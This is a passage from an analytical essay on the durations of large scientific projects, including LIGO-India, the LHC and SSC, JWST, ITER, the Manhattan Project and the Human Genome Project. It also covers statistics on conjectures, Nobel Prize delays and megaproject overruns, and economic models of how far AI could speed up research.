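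The remaining work is also substantial. The contractor, L&amp;T, has 48 months to put up buildings that can tolerate almost no vibration and to make and install 8 km of vacuum tube (L&amp;T, 2026). The surroundings have to stay quiet too. *Atomic Energy Director Reviews LIGO India Project In Hingoli* (Gajbhiye, 2026) reports a meeting about restrictions on quarrying, blasting, railways and wind turbines up to 60 km away.

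The target of 2030 looks optimistic. In 2015, Unnikrishnan expected the detector to be working by 2022. In 2016, The Hindu put it at least eight years away, and *Terrestrial Laser Interferometers* gave 2027. For years, then, the expected opening remained six to eight years away. L&T's deadline falls in early 2030, and Unnikrishnan's plan allowed three years from the start of assembly to operation. Unless the installers can start well before the builders finish, as they did at the original LIGO, 2033 seems more likely. Adhikari is more hopeful. Hindustan Times' *LIGO-India could be ready before 2030 deadline, says project scientist* quoted Adhikari in July 2026 as saying that the project could be complete before the deadline. In September, Sakal's *LIGO India Hingoli* (2026) reported that the builders were still levelling the ground.

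### Two machines for one particle

In 1964, theorists predicted the Higgs boson, a particle associated with the field that gives other elementary particles their mass. Physicists found it in 2012. For much of the 48 years in between, they did not know how powerful a collider they needed, because they could not calculate the particle's mass from the theory.

By the mid-1980s there were plans for two large proton colliders. American physicists wanted to build the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), which would smash protons together at 40 TeV (trillion electronvolts) in a new tunnel 87 km around. At CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, physicists proposed a Large Hadron Collider (LHC) of 14 TeV in a 27 km tunnel that CERN was already planning for another machine. A collider with less energy can partly compensate by producing more collisions. As *The LHC Timeline* (2017) explains, protons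 consist of smaller particles that do the actual colliding, each with only part of the proton's energy. With enough collisions, some will involve particles with an unusually large share. The LHC's designers therefore planned for very intense beams.

President Reagan backed the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) in January 1987. Its price started at a little over $4 billion, according to AIP's *Looking Back* (1993), and by 1989 officials were promising to build it for $5.9 billion or not at all. In June 1993, GAO, the audit office of Congress, put the price above $11 billion in *Federal Research* (1993). GAO also calculated that yearly limits on funding would lengthen construction and add between $1.6 billion and $2.4 billion, so Congress was partly causing the overruns its members complained about. Congress cancelled the project in October 1993. That month, AIP listed the budget deficit,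 poor bookkeeping and the lack of foreign money among the reasons, and noted that 81 of the 113 newly elected representatives who voted were against the collider.

*A bridge too far* (Riordan, 2016) compares the SSC with the LHC and concludes that the SSC was too big for one country. Riordan, a historian, estimates that building it in Texas instead of next to an existing laboratory added about $2 billion, because the project had to start without buildings or staff. CERN reused its tunnel and its experienced engineers. It also answered to a council of member states that usually decided by consensus, so the LHC survived a large cost overrun in 2001 without facing a yearly vote on its existence. The Americans also needed foreign partners but gave them little say. *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN* (2015) recounts that when European and Japanese representatives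 asked whether they could still discuss the design, the head of the American delegation told them to join or leave it.

Riordan thinks a smaller American collider would probably have survived and found the Higgs boson long before 2012. His argument relies on hindsight, as he partly concedes. The particle turned out to be light enough for a smaller machine, but the physicists who insisted on 40 TeV wanted one that would give an answer even if the particle was heavy.

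The LHC was also slow. CERN's council approved it in December 1994, ten years after the first workshop. Engineers spent much of that decade developing the superconducting magnets and had working prototypes only in 1994, so earlier approval might have saved less time than it seems. According to CERN's *Switching on the Large Hadron Collider*, the cancellation of the SSC also helped end the political deadlock.

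More ordinary problems delayed construction. Lyn Evans, who led the project, recalls in the same account that four suppliers went bankrupt. The line that was to carry coolant around the tunnel came a year late and held up the project, so hundreds of finished magnets waited outdoors in car parks. When the first beam went around in September 2008, the team needed two hours to get it working, compared with two months for CERN's previous collider in 1989.

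Nine days later, a joint between two magnets failed. Engineers had put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000 per joint, and there were 10,000 joints, so they should have expected about one failure. If the joints fail independently, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-4})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63$$

The team had tested seven of the machine's eight sectors at full energy but ran out of time to test the eighth, where the joint failed. Repairs and improvements took 14 months. Evans considers the accident a blessing for the experimenters, who used the time to calibrate their detectors and could then start faster. Research began in March 2010, and by July 2012 the experimenters had found the Higgs boson. Collecting the data took a little over two of the LHC's 28 years.

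### Testing what nobody can repair

The James Webb Space Telescope could not have been repaired after a failure like the LHC's, because it operates about 1.5 million km from Earth, where no repair crew can reach it. On the way there, it had to unfold a sunshield the size of a tennis court. *Key JWST Events*, from STScI, the institute that operates the telescope, puts the time from conception to launch at 32 years. Fox News reports that the launch was originally planned for 2007 and that early cost estimates were as low as $1 billion.

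GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021) measures the delay against a more realistic plan from 2009. By May 2021, the cost had grown by 95% to about $9.7 billion and the launch had been delayed by 88 months. Assembly and testing had taken about ten years. The finished telescope was too big to unfold in a chamber that imitates the cold and vacuum of space, so engineers tested components under space conditions, then increasingly large assemblies at room temperature, and relied on calculation and simulation for the rest.

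Each mistake was expensive because workers had already assembled so much of the telescope by the time anybody noticed it. An independent review board described three cases in a report that NASA (2018) published with its replies. Technicians cleaned some valves with a solvent without asking the manufacturer whether it was safe, and then had to take the valves out of the spacecraft to repair or replace them. A technician misread an instruction and wired a test so that it put too high a voltage on some sensors, and the inspector took the technician's word that the wiring was right. Workers also left the lock nuts on the sunshield's covers less tight than usual so that the bolts would not snag the thin membrane. This weakened the locks, and a test that shook the spacecraft with sound left loose hardware inside it. Before that test, two review panels had thought a launch in 2020 was feasible.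 NASA then moved the launch to March 2021.

The solvent and wiring errors happened partly because people didn't read instructions or ask questions. Software that compared every procedure with the manufacturer's instructions might have caught them. A small error could cause months of delay, so an hour of checking might save far more time than it took. The problem with the nuts was different, because someone had thought about them, but solving one problem created another that only a physical test exposed. Careful testing does not account for all of the 88 months. GAO also blames early management problems, the contractor's performance and thin financial reserves.

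### Parts from seven partners

ITER is a fusion reactor under construction in southern France. It is designed to use magnets to confine a gas of hydrogen nuclei hot enough to fuse, and to release ten times as much heat as its operators put into the gas. The idea of an international project dates from a 1985 summit between Reagan and the Soviet leader Gorbachev. The seven partners (China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States) signed the agreement in 2006, and it took effect in 2007.

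The partners contribute mostly parts instead of cash, because each wants its own industry to learn how to make them. Factories in South Korea and Europe share the work of making the nine sections of the steel vessel that will contain the hot gas. This spreads the cost, but the sections are as tall as a four-storey building and have to fit together to within millimetres, and nobody had made anything like them before. When the first sections arrived, their edges did not match closely enough to be welded as planned. Inspectors also found cracks in the cooling pipes of the heat shields. The project had to remove one section that was already in the assembly pit.

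*Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN* quotes ITER's director as saying in 2015 that the cost had tripled since the agreement and that the start had slipped from 2016 to perhaps 2023. In 2024, ITER's managers presented a schedule that puts the start of research in 2034 and full magnetic power in 2036. Operation with the fuel that will produce most of the heat is scheduled for 2039. The new schedule added about €5 billion to the cost.

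ITER's delays had causes beyond the number of countries involved. The LHC also depended on parts from many countries, but CERN had designed most of the machine itself, employed the people who assembled it, and had been building colliders for decades. ITER's organizers had to create a new organization while designing a new type of machine, and they had less control over their suppliers.

### Two fast projects

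The US Army took over the development of an atomic bomb in the summer of 1942 and tested one in July 1945. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, roughly $30 billion today, and employed about 130,000 people at its peak.

Making the fuel for a bomb was harder than working out the physics. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the kind a bomb needs, and plutonium hardly exists in nature. By the end of 1942, the project's leaders had several possible ways to produce these materials but no proof that any would work on an industrial scale. They decided to build two kinds of uranium plant and the plutonium reactors at the same time, and added a third kind of uranium plant in 1944. None of the uranium plants performed well enough alone, so the operators passed the uranium from one to the next.

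Spare capacity saved time too. When the first large plutonium reactor started up in September 1944, it shut down within hours because a reaction product was absorbing the neutrons that kept it going. As a precaution, the engineers at DuPont had built about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists asked for, and filling them solved the problem. At Los Alamos, physicists discovered in 1944 that the simplest bomb design would not work with plutonium. A small group had been studying a harder alternative since 1943, and the laboratory reorganized around that design within weeks.

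By peacetime standards, much of this effort was wasted. The electromagnetic uranium plant cost almost half a billion dollars, and its operators had shut down nearly all of it by the end of 1946 because another method was cheaper. The hurry also left radioactive waste that the government is still cleaning up at the plutonium site in Washington State. Makers of Covid-19 vaccines later took a similar financial risk when they built up production before their trials had finished.

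The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA, with a plan for 15 years and $3 billion. It finished in 2003, two years early and under budget. The work was unusually easy to divide. Biologists cut the DNA into overlapping pieces of some 150,000 letters, worked out roughly where each belonged, and had laboratories in six countries read different pieces at the same time. If one laboratory fell behind, others could take over its share.

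But for most of the first eight years of the Human Genome Project, the participants made maps and improved the machines. Then, in roughly 15 months, the share of human DNA they had read rose from about 10% to more than 90%. This was partly due to competition. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter set up a company, Celera, to read the genome first, and the public laboratories brought forward a rough draft. That draft, announced in 2000, had about 150,000 gaps. The 2003 version still left out about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the available machines could not put in order. Biologists completed these only in 2022. Counted to then, the project took 32 years, as long as the James Webb telescope.

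### One LIGO site or two

Large projects still face political risk after their instruments work. In 2025, the Trump administration proposed cutting the NSF's budget for the following year from $9 billion to $3.9 billion and LIGO's operating funds by 39.6%. Gwynne reports in *US astronomy facing ‘extinction level’ event following Trump’s 2026 budget request* that one of LIGO's two American sites might have to close.

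The loss would have been much greater than half. Two equally good detectors together can reach about √2 times as far as one, so closing one shrinks the volume of space they cover to

$$\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)^3 \approx 0.35$$

of what it was. The astrophysicist Lieke van Son gives the same 35% in Scientific American's *We Just Discovered the Sounds of Spacetime. Let’s Keep Listening*. A single detector also can't confirm its own signals, so only the clearest would count, and van Son estimates that LIGO would find 10 to 20% of the events it would otherwise have found. Van Son was arguing against the cut, and Virgo or KAGRA could confirm some signals. Still, at that rate LIGO would need five to ten years to collect what it now collects in one, for a saving of $19 million a year.

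A Senate committee objected in July 2025. In January 2026, Congress passed a spending law that gave the NSF $8.75 billion, more than twice the request. When LIGO-India broke ground that April, Neith could still call it the world's fifth observatory of its kind, counting both American sites and those in Italy and Japan. Both American sites had stayed open, but Congress decides the NSF's funding every year, and a detector needs its specialists to stay longer than that.

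### What a few cases can show

A single case can show that an advantage is not enough to get a large project built quickly. LIGO-India had a proven design and most of its difficult parts, and still took more than 14 years to go from proposal to ground-breaking. So finishing an invention sooner, with or without AI, does not guarantee an earlier observatory. Plenty of money has not been enough for ITER, and the support of two presidents was not enough for the SSC.

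The number of years each cause added is much harder to estimate. The SSC and the LHC differed in size, site, management, funding and foreign support, and any of these could have decided the outcome. The Manhattan Project had money, parallel routes and wartime urgency together, so we can't tell from its success which mattered most. India's government also differs from America's, and another LIGO detector in the United States might have been built much faster.

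The choice of cases can also mislead, because failed projects have no completion date and tend to drop out of the record of how long science takes. People remember the Manhattan Project as a model of speed because it worked. The American "war on cancer" of 1971 also had money and a president's backing, but it did not produce a quick cure. *Modern and Future Colliders* (2020) lists three large colliders, including the SSC, that governments stopped in the last decades of the twentieth century before they ever ran. Their magnet research made later colliders cheaper, so some of the years of work behind the LHC's success were spent on these earlier projects.

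## Durations across large samples of advances

To find out how long advances take beyond a few famous cases, researchers have collected dates for mathematical conjectures, discoveries that won Nobel Prizes, and thousands of construction projects, a few of them scientific.

### How long conjectures stay open

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. In 2014, researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, collected the conjectures they could find on Wikipedia and looked up when each was proposed and when, if ever, it was settled. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* gives the results after a 2020 update.

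The difficulty is what to do with the conjectures that are still open. If you leave them out, you get the average for problems that mathematicians managed to solve, which is too short. AI Impacts used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends. Take five conjectures. Mathematicians solved one after 10 years and another after 30, and the other three are still open after 20, 40 and 60 years. At the 10-year mark, one of five falls, so 4/5 remain. By the 30-year mark, the conjecture that is only 20 years old has left the count, because nobody knows whether it will last that long. One of the remaining three falls, so 2/3 of them survive. The estimated share still open after 30 years is

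$$\frac{4}{5} \times \frac{2}{3} \approx 0.53$$

For the real conjectures, the curve closely fits an exponential with a half-life of 117 years. Half are still open after 117 years, a quarter after 234, and so on. The share $S$ still open after $t$ years is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/117}, \qquad S(50) = 2^{-50/117} \approx 0.74$$

An exponential distribution implies that about 74% of conjectures are still open after 50 years and about 59% after 90 years, which makes the Navier–Stokes problem fairly ordinary for a famous conjecture. It also implies that the chance of a solution in any given year, here about 0.6%, is the same for a conjecture that has been open for a century as for a new one.

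Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures from Wikipedia's list, of which 60 were solved and 84 open. They tried four kinds of distribution and could not tell which fitted best, so it would be risky to read much into the shape of the curve. Under the simplest, an exponential, each open conjecture has a 1% chance of being solved each year. This means an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69, so 61% would still be open after 50 years. The half-lives found by the two teams that started from Wikipedia differ by a factor of 1.7.

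Hisano and Sornette also show that averaging only the solved problems understates how long conjectures take to solve. The number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, roughly in line with the world's population. Most conjectures are therefore young, and any young ones already solved must have been solved quickly. If the true average wait is 100 years, then by their formula, the average among problems solved so far is 1/(0.01 + 0.02), or about 33 years.

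Forecasting from such data is easy to get wrong. In 2010, New Scientist used 18 solved problems to estimate a 50% chance that somebody would settle P versus NP by 2024. (The question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.) Hisano and Sornette lowered the estimate to 41%, which matches the chance of a solution within 53 years of 1971, when the question was new. But by 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years. At 1% a year, the chance of a solution in the remaining twelve was only about 11%, and nobody solved it by 2024.

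The most serious bias is in which conjectures are remembered. A conjecture that a student settles in two weeks rarely appears on Wikipedia, and Hisano and Sornette suspect that even those that lasted a few decades are badly underrepresented. This makes the half-life too long for conjectures in general. Bergal mentions a bias in the other direction, that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it. The missing quick solutions surely matter more than that bias for everyday mathematics, but 117 years may not be far off for the famous problems that people usually ask about.

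AI Impacts' data end in 2020, five years before AI began to solve well-known conjectures. The 117-year figure is so a useful baseline for mathematics without AI, but a poor forecast for the problems that are still open.

### The wait for a Nobel Prize

Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues (2014), in *The Nobel Prize delay*, measured the time from the publication of a discovery to its prize. They took the year of publication from the Nobel Foundation's website where they could, and otherwise searched the laureate's papers for the most relevant one. The delay grew by about 1.2% a year in physics and 0.8% in chemistry and in medicine. At those rates it doubles in 58 years and 87 years. The change in the share of quick and slow prizes is easier to picture:

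| Field | Within 10 years, before 1940 | Within 10 years, after 1985 | Over 20 years, before 1940 | Over 20 years, after 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 61% | 15% | 11% | 60% |
| Chemistry | 48% | 18% | 15% | 52% |
| Medicine | 45% | 9% | 24% | 49% |

The delays have stayed long since then. In September 2023, Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research* reported that the average delay over the previous decade was 30 years in chemistry and 26 in medicine, with physics in between.

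These figures measure the time from publication to the prize, which includes waiting for confirmation and recognition but not the research itself. Peter Higgs and François Englert published their theory in 1964 and received the Nobel Prize in 2013, a year after physicists found the particle. LIGO's leaders received theirs in 2017, one year after the paper that announced the detection. By this measure LIGO was extremely fast, although 45 years had passed since Weiss's design study.

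Prizes can also take longer to arrive even if research has not slowed. A Nobel committee can honor at most two discoveries in a field each year, so if scientists make more worthy discoveries than that, a backlog forms and the delay grows. Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues doubt this explanation, because graphene and the accelerating expansion of the universe won prizes quickly and exceptional discoveries do not seem to have become more common. They suspect that breakthroughs in physics have become rarer. But a committee with a long backlog could still honor the most spectacular discoveries first, so a few quick prizes are weak evidence against a backlog. According to the Scientific American article (a reprint from Nature), Yian Yin of Cornell University thinks the delays could come from a growing number of breakthroughs, or from discoveries whose importance nobody saw for decades. The delays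 are compatible with falling research productivity but cannot establish it.

The longest waits are missing from the data. The committees do not choose people who have died, so a discoverer who dies while waiting never enters the sample.

### How late large projects finish

For scientific instruments, the best regular statistics come from GAO, whose auditors compare NASA's and the NSF's large projects with their official schedules. GAO's *NASA* (2026), published in July, covers 36 projects that each cost more than $250 million. Of the 18 that engineers were building and testing, only two reported a new delay that year, of one month each.

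The delays nevertheless added up to 14 years, or about nine months per project. Three projects accounted for about nine and a half of those years: the Orion crew capsule, an experimental supersonic aircraft, and a radar satellite that NASA developed with India. The other 15 averaged under four months, and one space probe launched three months early. Cost overruns have been just as uneven. GAO's *NASA* (2025) found that three of 53 projects had caused almost half of the total since 2009.

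The total delay is a poor guide to whether NASA is improving, because projects leave the list when they finish. In the 2026 review, the total rose by 11 months even though the projects on the list had together gained a month on their schedules. It rose because two projects that had finished early left the list and no longer offset the late ones.

The NSF's facilities have done worse. GAO's *National Science Foundation* (2024) reported delays at all five of the large facilities then under construction. By July 2025, seven were under construction, and GAO's *Schedule Delays Continue for Some Major and Midscale Research Infrastructure Projects* (2026) found that four of them had slipped by another 4 to 27 months in about a year. The 27-month delay was for a set of three research ships.

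All of these facilities stayed within their authorized costs, but that doesn't show they were built as planned, because a 2008 NSF policy says managers should normally cut parts of a project before asking for more money. A building project at an Antarctic research station has shrunk from six buildings to one.

Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford researcher, and his colleagues have the largest collection of project data. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, in strategy+business, describes a database of more than 16,000 projects, 91.5% of which finished late, over budget or both. The database has since grown to over 22,000 projects, according to the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026). Half of the projects kept to their budgets, 8% kept to both budget and schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the benefits their planners had promised.

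The averages differ greatly by type of project. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2019), in *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, a study for an inquiry into a Canadian dam, give these figures, measured from the decision to build:

| Type | Projects in the sample | Average schedule overrun | Share that finished late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 39 | 0% | 22% |
| Roads | 963 | 20% | 71% |
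| Wind power | 53 | 22% | 64% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 274 | 42% | 80% |
| Rail | 308 | 48% | 80% |
| Nuclear power | 191 | 65% | 93% |

Overruns also vary widely within a type of project. The median dam overran its schedule by 27%, but individual dams ranged from 29% early to 402% late. A dam planned to take four years would take about five at the median overrun and about 20 at the largest on record.

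### Why they finish late

Flyvbjerg and Budzier blame the estimates. Some planners deceive themselves by being too optimistic. Others deliberately promise too much, because an honest schedule might lose funding to a rival project. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018), a review of the explanations, calls such deliberate overpromising lying. Flyvbjerg and Budzier reject honest error because it should make projects finish early as often as late, and should shrink as planners learn. But 80% of dams finished late, and their average overrun had not changed in 60 years.

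The part about both sides is weaker than it looks. Suppose a step needs two deliveries, and each, independently, is as likely to come a month early as a month late. Neither estimate is biased. But the step has to wait for the later delivery, which is early only if both are, so the average delay in months is

$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times (-1) + \tfrac{3}{4} \times (+1) = +0.5$$

With ten such deliveries, the average delay is almost the full month. A planner can therefore combine honest estimates into a schedule that is nearly always too short. The 60 years without improvement are harder to excuse, because experienced planners should have learned to allow for this effect.

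Technical novelty is another possible cause. Solar farms, which consist of thousands of identical panels, finish on time, unlike nuclear plants. *How to Solve Big Problems* (Ansar and Flyvbjerg, 2022) compared 181 NASA missions with 22 by the rocket company SpaceX, which reuses and gradually improves the same designs. From the decision to build to the first successful launch, NASA took 82 months on average and SpaceX 49. The comparison favors SpaceX because many NASA missions had to develop a new scientific instrument as well as launch it, but that is also a reason to think that novelty makes projects take longer.

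Budzier told the Project Management Institute that the biggest warning sign of a cost blowout is people calling their project unique, because they then stop learning from earlier projects. LIGO and the James Webb telescope were in fact unique. But even in science, novelty explains less than one might expect, and projects are also delayed by problems common in ordinary construction. The NSF attributes its recent delays partly to labor shortages, poor work by contractors and uncertain budgets, and the research ships are late mainly because of problems at the shipyard.

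Chapman (2024), in *Project delivery performance*, objects that outsiders cannot check Flyvbjerg's database, and instead examines all 138 major road schemes that England completed between 2001 and 2016. The median cost overrun was 2.4%, and in the later half of the period the typical scheme cost 6% less than planned. Flyvbjerg and Budzier give a mean overrun of 24% for roads, which is higher partly because a few very large overruns raise a mean much more than a median. Chapman's figures cover costs and not schedules, and roads are very different from gravitational-wave detectors. But the figures suggest that planners can learn, at least when they repeatedly build similar things.

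Much of this dispute matters less than it seems to for estimating how much time AI could save, because an overrun is the gap between a plan and what happened. If a team doubled all its estimates, its overruns might disappear, but it would not finish any sooner. An AI that corrected planners' optimism would give governments more accurate dates and perhaps lead them to approve different projects, but it would save time only if it also improved the plans. There may be room for that, since Budzier says that the few projects that met all their targets spent 20 to 30% of their cost on planning, compared with the usual 3 to 5%. But only about one project in 200 met all its targets, and careful planners may be better at everything else too.

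### What the dates leave out

In all the samples, waits of years or decades were normal long before AI could have affected them. The conjectures and the building projects also both have a long tail of extreme cases, which pulls the average above the typical duration. For example, with a half-life of 117 years, the average conjecture would take about 169 years.

None of the samples records how the time divides between thinking, building and waiting. The time a conjecture stays open includes decades when nobody works on it as well as decades when hundreds of people do. The project databases leave out early work. *Should we build more large dams?* (2014) found that large dams take 8.6 years on average, not counting the studies and political negotiations beforehand. NASA's official schedules begin only after engineers have developed the technology and a preliminary design, and an NSF facility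 can take ten years to get from concept to construction.

Such a database would list LIGO as a five-year project that finished on time if it counted from the 1994 plan to the 1999 inauguration. It would leave out the prototypes, the struggle for approval and the 16 years between the inauguration and the first detection. Applying Amdahl's law to LIGO requires knowing what share of the full 43 years AI could have sped up, which can be worked out only from LIGO's own history.

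## Models of research bottlenecks, applied to LIGO

To estimate how much AI could have shortened LIGO's 43 years, we need to know how much a gain in one part of research speeds up the whole. Economists have several models of this, but they built most of them for entire economies, so the models need some adapting before they apply to a single observatory.

### More researchers for the same growth

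A knowledge production function relates the new ideas that appear in a year to the number of researchers and the knowledge they start from. A common form is

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha S$$

Here $A$ is the stock of knowledge, $\dot A$ is its yearly increase, $S$ is the number of researchers and $\alpha$ is their research productivity. Economists usually measure $A$ by how productive the economy is. If $\alpha$ were constant, a workforce that stayed at a thousand researchers could add 2% to the stock every year forever.

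In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested this and found research productivity falling almost everywhere they looked. Their best example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen by about 6.8% a year. For crop yields, it has fallen by about 5% a year. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while economic growth has slowed a little, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

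On these figures, a one-off gain from AI would be temporary. If AI made every chip researcher ten times as productive and then stopped improving, a decline of 6.8% a year would cancel the whole gain in about 34 years. But AI that kept adding more than about 7% a year to the research effort would more than offset the decline.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to measuring progress in percentages. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds about 32 million times as many transistors as the first did. It argues that needing a couple of dozen times as many researchers to do this is hardly a sign of trouble. Bloom and colleagues partly agree, suggesting that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title for their paper. Their result therefore does not mean that each discovery takes longer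 than the last. Percentages are still a sensible measure for a gravitational-wave detector, because halving its noise always multiplies the volume of space it can observe by eight.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, model research productivity, $\alpha$, as the product of four numbers, one each for finding questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them. A weak stage lowers the product, which is how they describe a bottleneck. In a speech on the same model, *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) contrasts software with drugs and chips. In software, AI can repeat all four stages thousands of times without any physical work, while testing drugs and chips requires it.

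However, if a model multiplies ideas by testing, making ideas ten times better raises predicted progress tenfold even when testing does not change. In 1975 Rainer Weiss had a workable design but no money for a prototype, and ten times as many good ideas would not have produced ten times the progress. Describing that situation requires a model in which strength in one area can't fully make up for weakness in another.

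### Weak links

Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, has developed such a model. His *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) illustrates the idea of a weak link with the space shuttle *Challenger*, lost in 1986 because a rubber seal had turned brittle in the cold. The joint that stopped the Large Hadron Collider for 14 months from 2008 was a weak link of the same kind.

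How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. It is high for butter and oil, because a cook can usually replace one with the other, and close to zero for flour and yeast. If the elasticity is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one ingredient can produce unlimited output even if the others stay scarce, but if it is below 1, the scarce ingredients cap output.

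Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate where the ceiling lies. Let $s$ be the share of total cost that goes to some set of tasks and $\sigma$ the elasticity between tasks. If machines become infinitely good at that set and nothing else changes, output rises by the factor

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

They apply it to software, which is about 2% of the American economy, and to all the work that people could do at a computer, which they put at a third. The last column extends the formula to 90%:

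| Elasticity | Software (2%) | All cognitive work (33%) | 90% of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.007 | 1.14 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.38 | 1,000 |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Infinitely good AI for all cognitive work could thus raise output by 14%, or could more than triple it, depending on a number that nobody can observe directly. When that number is 0.5, the formula becomes $1/(1-s)$, the same ceiling as in Amdahl's law.

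Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, the value a survey of studies found for the elasticity between machines and workers, though other recent estimates lie between 0.4 and 0.7. They also offer indirect evidence that computing does not easily replace other things. Computers' share of income in American business has fallen from 4.3% to 3.0% since about 2000, whereas easy replacement should have led firms to spend a growing share of their money on computing as it got cheaper. This is good evidence about the computers of the past, which could not take over a researcher's tasks one after another. Jones and Tonetti allow for that by letting machines spread to new tasks. In their reconstruction, if this spread had stopped in 1950, the private economy would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth.

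In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones applies the same reasoning to research itself. He uses an elasticity equivalent to 0.5, the estimate for the median scientific field, although that estimate comes from differences between the people on research teams, not machines. About a third of research spending goes on things other than people. If all those things became infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times as fast.

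Charles Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only 1.5 for the same share and elasticity. The results differ because Benjamin Jones assumes a fixed budget. When machines cost almost nothing, the third of the budget that used to pay for them goes to the remaining work. That work then gets 1.5 times as much money, which raises the result from 1.5 to 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5). This assumption is reasonable for a laboratory that can hire more people, but LIGO could not have used its savings to get a faster vote in Congress.

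The 2.25 figure also depends on AI improving every machine used in research, but AI is only one of those machines. Benjamin Jones lists gravitational-wave detectors among the others. If AI does half of the non-human tasks and the other half stay as they are, even infinitely good AI speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.44.

If all the instruments again become infinitely productive and AI also does a quarter of the researchers' own tasks, the ceiling on acceleration is 4. If AI does 90% of those tasks, the ceiling is 225. If half of the non-human tasks stay as they are, these ceilings fall to about 2.3 and 18. AI would then have to take over more than three quarters of the researchers' tasks, instead of about half, for a tenfold acceleration.

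Critics mostly dispute how soon the weak links will disappear. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) puts economic growth at 30% a year or more by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, because automation could come earlier than they assume. Both views are compatible with the table above.

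For LIGO, the bigger problem is that these models weight tasks by cost. The buildings and vacuum system accounted for about 80% of the initial construction cost, but all of construction took only 5 of the 43 years. Prototyping cost little and took 17 years. A model based on spending would make LIGO look like a construction project, on which AI could save little time, even though most of the 43 years went to research and to finding and reducing noise.

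### Insight that has to come in order

In a paper on the novelty bottleneck, Liang applies Amdahl's law to thinking and uses time as the measure. Liang assumes that about 90% of scientific labor is routine and 10% is a chain of insights, each dependent on the one before. More AI agents can divide the routine work but can't shorten the chain, so the speed-up can't exceed tenfold (1/0.10).

Liang presents this as an explanation of a well-known prediction that AI will compress a century of biology into 5 to 10 years. The numbers fit less well than that. Ten is the limit if the routine work takes no time at all. With the tenfold acceleration of routine work that Liang calls plausible, the overall factor is

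$$\frac{1}{0.10 + 0.90/10} \approx 5.3$$

and the century takes 19 years. Five years would require a factor of 20, which is above the cap.

The 10% is also an assumption, and Liang's own discussion of self-improving AI weakens the cap further. Serial insights have to come in order, but an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could get through a year of them in a few days. The cap therefore applies only if people supply the insights, or AI supplies them no faster than people would. Liang also expects the model to fail if AI systems learn to handle novelty during a task.

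A less prominent model in Liang's paper may be more relevant to big science. In it, team members each work with AI and then have to fit their results together, so the more each person produces, the more there is to fit. With Liang's parameters, AI that makes everyone ten times as productive reduces the ideal team from 100 people to 18 and shortens the project by a factor of only 1.8. The parameters are invented, and AI could presumably help with the fitting, but LIGO's 300 interacting control loops presented a similar problem.

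### Different limits for different fields

Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, lists five bottlenecks in science: deep thinking, routine labor, experiments and data, infrastructure and money, and verification, which includes regulation. AI mainly speeds up the first two. Duraisamy, who works on turbulence, guesses that AI could address perhaps 90% of the work in pure mathematics, making it about ten times faster, and perhaps 30% in commercial aviation, making it about 1.4 times faster. The aviation figure is lower because people still have to build prototypes, satisfy regulators, retrain pilots and replace fleets.

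Duraisamy makes clear that these are guesses, and the one for mathematics already looks low for single problems such as Navier–Stokes. But the order of the two fields seems right, and others arrive at a similar order. Benjamin Jones expects enormous gains from superhuman AI in pure mathematics and perhaps modest ones in particle physics. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that formal and theoretical fields will speed up first, because software has made their results easy to check, and that other sciences will follow to the extent that they can remove their own bottlenecks in validation. The paper adds that computing power can limit even theory, since a single proof may need a great deal of it.

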